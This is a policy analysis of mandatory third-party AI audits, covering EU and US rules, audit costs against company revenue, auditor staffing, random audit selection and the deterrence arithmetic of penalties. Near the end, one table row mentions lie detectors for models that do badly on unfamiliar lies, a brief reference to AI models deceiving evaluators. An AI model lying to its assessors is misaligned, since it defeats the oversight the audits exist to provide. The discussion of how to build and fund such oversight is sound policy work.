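Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. For many uses, including hiring, providers do the assessment themselves. For some systems, an outside organization called a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and returns for periodic audits. *AI Audits* identifies these as the only outside audits the Act explicitly requires.

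If a self-assessment took 300 hours at $175 an hour, it would cost $52,500. A vendor can spread that over its customers, but a company that builds a hiring tool only for itself would pay the whole amount.

The Act does not generally require outside audits of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks providers of these models to include results from independent evaluators in a report on each model, or to explain why there are none. It also recommends regular outside security reviews. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code by September 2025. The option to explain helps a small provider that can't afford an evaluation, but a large provider could also use it to avoid an unwelcome one.

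The EU is stricter with the largest online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit at least once a year under its Digital Services Act. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. These audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as managing the risks of its recommendation system, and involve AI models only where the platform uses them.

| Rule | What gets checked | How often | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
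|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Yearly | Outside auditor | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if a company chooses | Registered or state-designated auditors | Law; rules for designation due by January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | | | Law; a state commission is to recommend a licensing system |
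| White House accord | The developer's safety controls | Not specified | Outside auditor | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |
| June 2026 executive order | Cyber risks of new models | Before release | US government | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Compliance and the adequacy of the framework | Twice a year | Federally licensed organization | Discussion draft from June |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act's requirements | Before sale, then periodically if an outside body is involved | The provider or a notified body | In force, with duties phased in |
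| EU general-purpose code | Model risks and security | With the report on each model | Independent evaluators, if any | Voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform's legal duties | Yearly | Independent auditor | In force |

### A $1 million audit at four companies

Whether a company can afford an audit depends mostly on its size. The table compares the hypothetical $450,000 audit and a more thorough $1 million audit (roughly the AAL-2 price) with four levels of yearly revenue.

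| Yearly revenue | $450,000 audit | $1 million audit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 9% | 20% |
| $50 million | 0.9% | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.0009% | 0.002% |

A $1 million audit equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A company with $5 million in annual revenue and a 10 percent profit margin would need two years of profit to pay for it.

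After Enron collapsed, the US Congress required outside auditors to examine public companies' controls over their financial reporting. Smaller public companies are now exempt from that outside audit, but their managers still have to assess the controls. A law on AI could similarly require every developer to assess its own models and only the larger ones to pay for an outside audit.

The accounting exemption for small companies is weaker support for exempting small AI companies than it seems. When a small company's accounts are false, its investors and lenders can lose only what they put in, so the possible harm shrinks with the company, but a small AI company could release a model that does damage out of all proportion to its size. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore proposes a threshold based on computing power instead of revenue, with mandatory outside testing for cyber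 security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Unlike the Illinois law, this would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

A revenue threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. A $1 million audit would cost a company 0.2 percent of its revenue at a $500 million threshold, which hardly any company would turn away customers to avoid, but 20 percent at a $5 million threshold. If lawmakers want to cover small developers, they could expand the audit's scope gradually as a company grows or pay for the audit through a levy.

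### Do mandates protect the largest companies?

In comments that NTIA cited in a March 2024 report, a branch of the US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group called the price modest compared with the cost of developing a system. The two groups probably had different companies in mind. A $450,000 audit adds less than half a percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but it costs nine times as much as a $50,000 project to adapt an existing model.

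A flat requirement would therefore favor incumbents, which can spread the fee over more revenue and already employ the lawyers and engineers who deal with auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already pay many of the costs of outside assessment, supported the Illinois bill. The law can't directly burden their smaller competitors because it doesn't apply to them.

Small companies may still feel pressure to get an audit if customers, insurers and courts come to expect one from everyone. The Business Software Alliance wants the law to state that not having an audit can't by itself prove negligence. That would protect small developers, but also large ones that avoid audits. Limiting the protection to companies below a certain size and level of risk would be better.

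Different rules in different states would raise the cost for everyone. Five separate $450,000 audits would cost $2.25 million. *AI Audits* recommends one set of evidence, based on the EU code's model report, with additions for each state. If each addition cost $40,000, one $450,000 audit with five additions would cost $650,000. California's law already requires the state agency to accept audits prepared for similar rules where practicable. Commenters suggested to NTIA that auditors ask companies specific questions instead of collecting all their data, which would also reduce security costs.

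In a letter about AB 1405, industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". That is an exaggeration, since the field has around 160 specialists, but the groups are right that standards are underdeveloped and qualified people are scarce. These problems are a better argument for requiring audits of a few large developers first than for waiting, because firms won't train many auditors until someone has to hire them.

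Supporters of mandates compare the fee with the harm an audit might prevent. The audit is worth its cost if

reduction in the probability of harm > (fee + cost of delay) / size of the harm

The worldwide outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 is a realistic example of the scale of harm. Estimates of the insured losses alone ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. A $1 million audit is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a $1.5 billion harm by at least 0.07 percentage points. If the audit also delays a release by a week and the developer loses the full $7 million in the earlier example, it has to lower the probability by at least 0.53 points.

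This makes a strong case for yearly audits of large developers, which don't delay anything. It is less useful for deciding how much testing to require before a release, because nobody knows how much a given audit lowers the probability of harm. The formula would justify almost any audit if the assumed catastrophe were large enough. The memo's other examples, such as the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's faked emissions tests, show that weak oversight can precede disasters, but not how often better audits would have prevented them.

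### What auditors can do in 30 days

The draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to CGTN (2026). Trump postponed signing the 90-day version after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The table shows what each period would mean for the hypothetical 1,600-hour audit.

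| Time before release | Hours that five people can work | People needed for 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 400 | 20 |
| 30 days | 857 | 9 or 10 |
| 90 days | 2,571 | 3 or 4 |

The order has a narrower purpose than a full audit. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that officials are meant to look for cyber security threats. A team that already has its tasks and software can finish a focused cyber test in thirty days. A full audit in that time would need nine or ten people, if the developer answered questions promptly and didn't change the model.

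Staffing audits gets harder when several developers release models at once. If specialists spend 40 percent of their time on audits, the field has the equivalent of about 60 full-time auditors. Six simultaneous 30-day audits would need 56. If each audit had to be finished in 14 days, the six would need 120, about twice as many as the field has.

Yearly audits of the company avoid this problem because auditors can schedule them for quiet months, but these audits can't stop a dangerous release. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse such a release, as it can ground an unsafe airplane, and that requires testing the model before the public gets it. A reasonable compromise would be a short, mostly automated test before each release, with the slower work done once or twice a year.

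### Choosing what to audit

A regulator with too few auditors to examine everything thoroughly can select by risk, giving the most capable models and most sensitive uses the deepest audits. The EU already does this with its list of high-risk uses. Companies can plan for such a rule, but they can also design a product to fall just outside the top tier. A tier that depends on test results also needs tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out how hard these are to build.

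A regulator can also wait to audit a model until there is a trigger, such as an incident or a big jump in ability. In the EU, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can issue an alert about a general-purpose model, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate (The Next Web). This approach reserves auditors for cases where something already looks wrong, but it depends on someone noticing. Anthropic itself did not find a January incident until August.

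Random selection covers what the other two methods miss. If each release has a one-in-four chance of an audit, a developer with five releases a year has a 76 percent chance of at least one:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

Many random audits will find nothing, but random selection prevents companies from preparing only the products they expect auditors to see. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, Europe similarly added independent checks of cars already on the road, alongside the laboratory tests that manufacturers had paid for.

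A regulator could combine all three methods within the 700 person-months that existing auditors can supply. If there were 50 major releases a year, the ten riskiest could each get an assessment the size of Apollo's work at OpenAI, which would take 240 person-months in total. A random quarter of the other 40 could get the smaller $450,000 audit, which would take another 100. Reserving 200 for incidents would bring the total to 540, leaving 160 spare for busy months.

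### When breaking a rule stops paying

Random audits deter companies only if the penalty is large enough. Let a be the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit detects a violation, F the penalty, and G what the company gains by breaking the rule. A company that breaks the rule gains G and expects to lose a × d × F, so breaking it doesn't pay if

a × d × F > G

Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping safety work it promised, and the penalty is $20 million. If audits detect half of all violations, the regulator has to audit more than 20 percent of releases, since 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million = $2 million. Solving for a gives

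a > G / (d × F)

so halving d doubles the number of audits needed.

| Violations that an audit detects | Share of releases to audit | Audits for 50 releases | Cost at $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10 | $4.5 million |
| 25% | 40% | 20 | $9 million |
| 10% | 100% | 50 | $22.5 million |
| 5% | 200% | Impossible | |

The regulator needs slightly more than the break-even points in the table. At a detection rate of 5 percent, even auditing every release wouldn't be enough, so the regulator would have to raise the penalty.

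A cheaper audit can still be the better choice if its price falls proportionally more than its detection rate. Twenty audits that each detect a quarter of violations cost less than ten that each detect half, if the cheaper ones cost under $225,000 each. But the formula assumes that violations are deliberate. If a weak audit misses an honest mistake, the mistake stays in the product no matter how large the penalty is.

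The penalty in the formula is the amount the company expects to pay. If the regulator acts on only half of the violations that auditors report, the number of audits needed doubles again. This kind of weak enforcement undermined New York City's hiring law. A small company may also be unable to pay. If paying $5 million would bankrupt it, a $20 million fine deters it no more than a $5 million one, and the regulator would have to audit 80 percent of its releases instead of 20 percent. When a small company has a dangerous model, the power to stop its release is therefore more useful to the regulator than a large fine.

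An earlier Illinois bill and a Michigan bill, both from 2025, capped the penalty for breaking their audit rules at $1 million. That penalty is enough to make a company buy a $450,000 audit, because the attorney general would easily notice a missing report. But it wouldn't stop a company from misleading its auditor to save $2 million, even if the company were certain to be caught.

The White House accord has no legal penalty, so any deterrent has to come from damage to a company's reputation. That damage could be substantial for the largest developers, since 0.1 percent of $50 billion in revenue is $50 million. But customers can react only to findings that become public, and the accord has auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

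### Which requirements the field could meet

The table sorts possible requirements by whether developers and auditors could meet them with the money, people and time available in December 2026.

| | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible now** | Yearly compliance audits of developers with over $500 million in revenue | At most 0.2% of revenue for a $1 million audit, and about 73 person-months of specialist work for ten developers |
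| | A fixed set of automated tests before each major release | Thousands of dollars and a few days |
| | Outside inquiries after serious incidents | Large developers can supply the computing, and a regulator can hold auditors in reserve |
| | Disclosure of an audit's scope, hours, number of runs and removed passages | Adds only a few hours to an audit |
| **Feasible if automation proves reliable** | A full audit of every major release within 30 days | Busy months would occupy nearly all specialists, but automating 80% of the testing would halve the hours |
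| | Continuous outside checks of widely used products | The checks are cheap, but having people review the false alarms isn't |
| | Separate audits of small companies' own AI tools | Affordable only if software or a shared vendor does most of the work |
| **Not yet feasible** | An assessment the size of Apollo's for every major release | 1,200 person-months a year, when the field has about 700 |
| | High or very high assurance (AAL-3 or AAL-4) | Auditors lack the methods and the access |
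| | Passing a lie detector before release | Detectors do badly on unfamiliar lies |
| | A $1 million audit for every developer, whatever its size | A fifth of yearly revenue for a company with $5 million |
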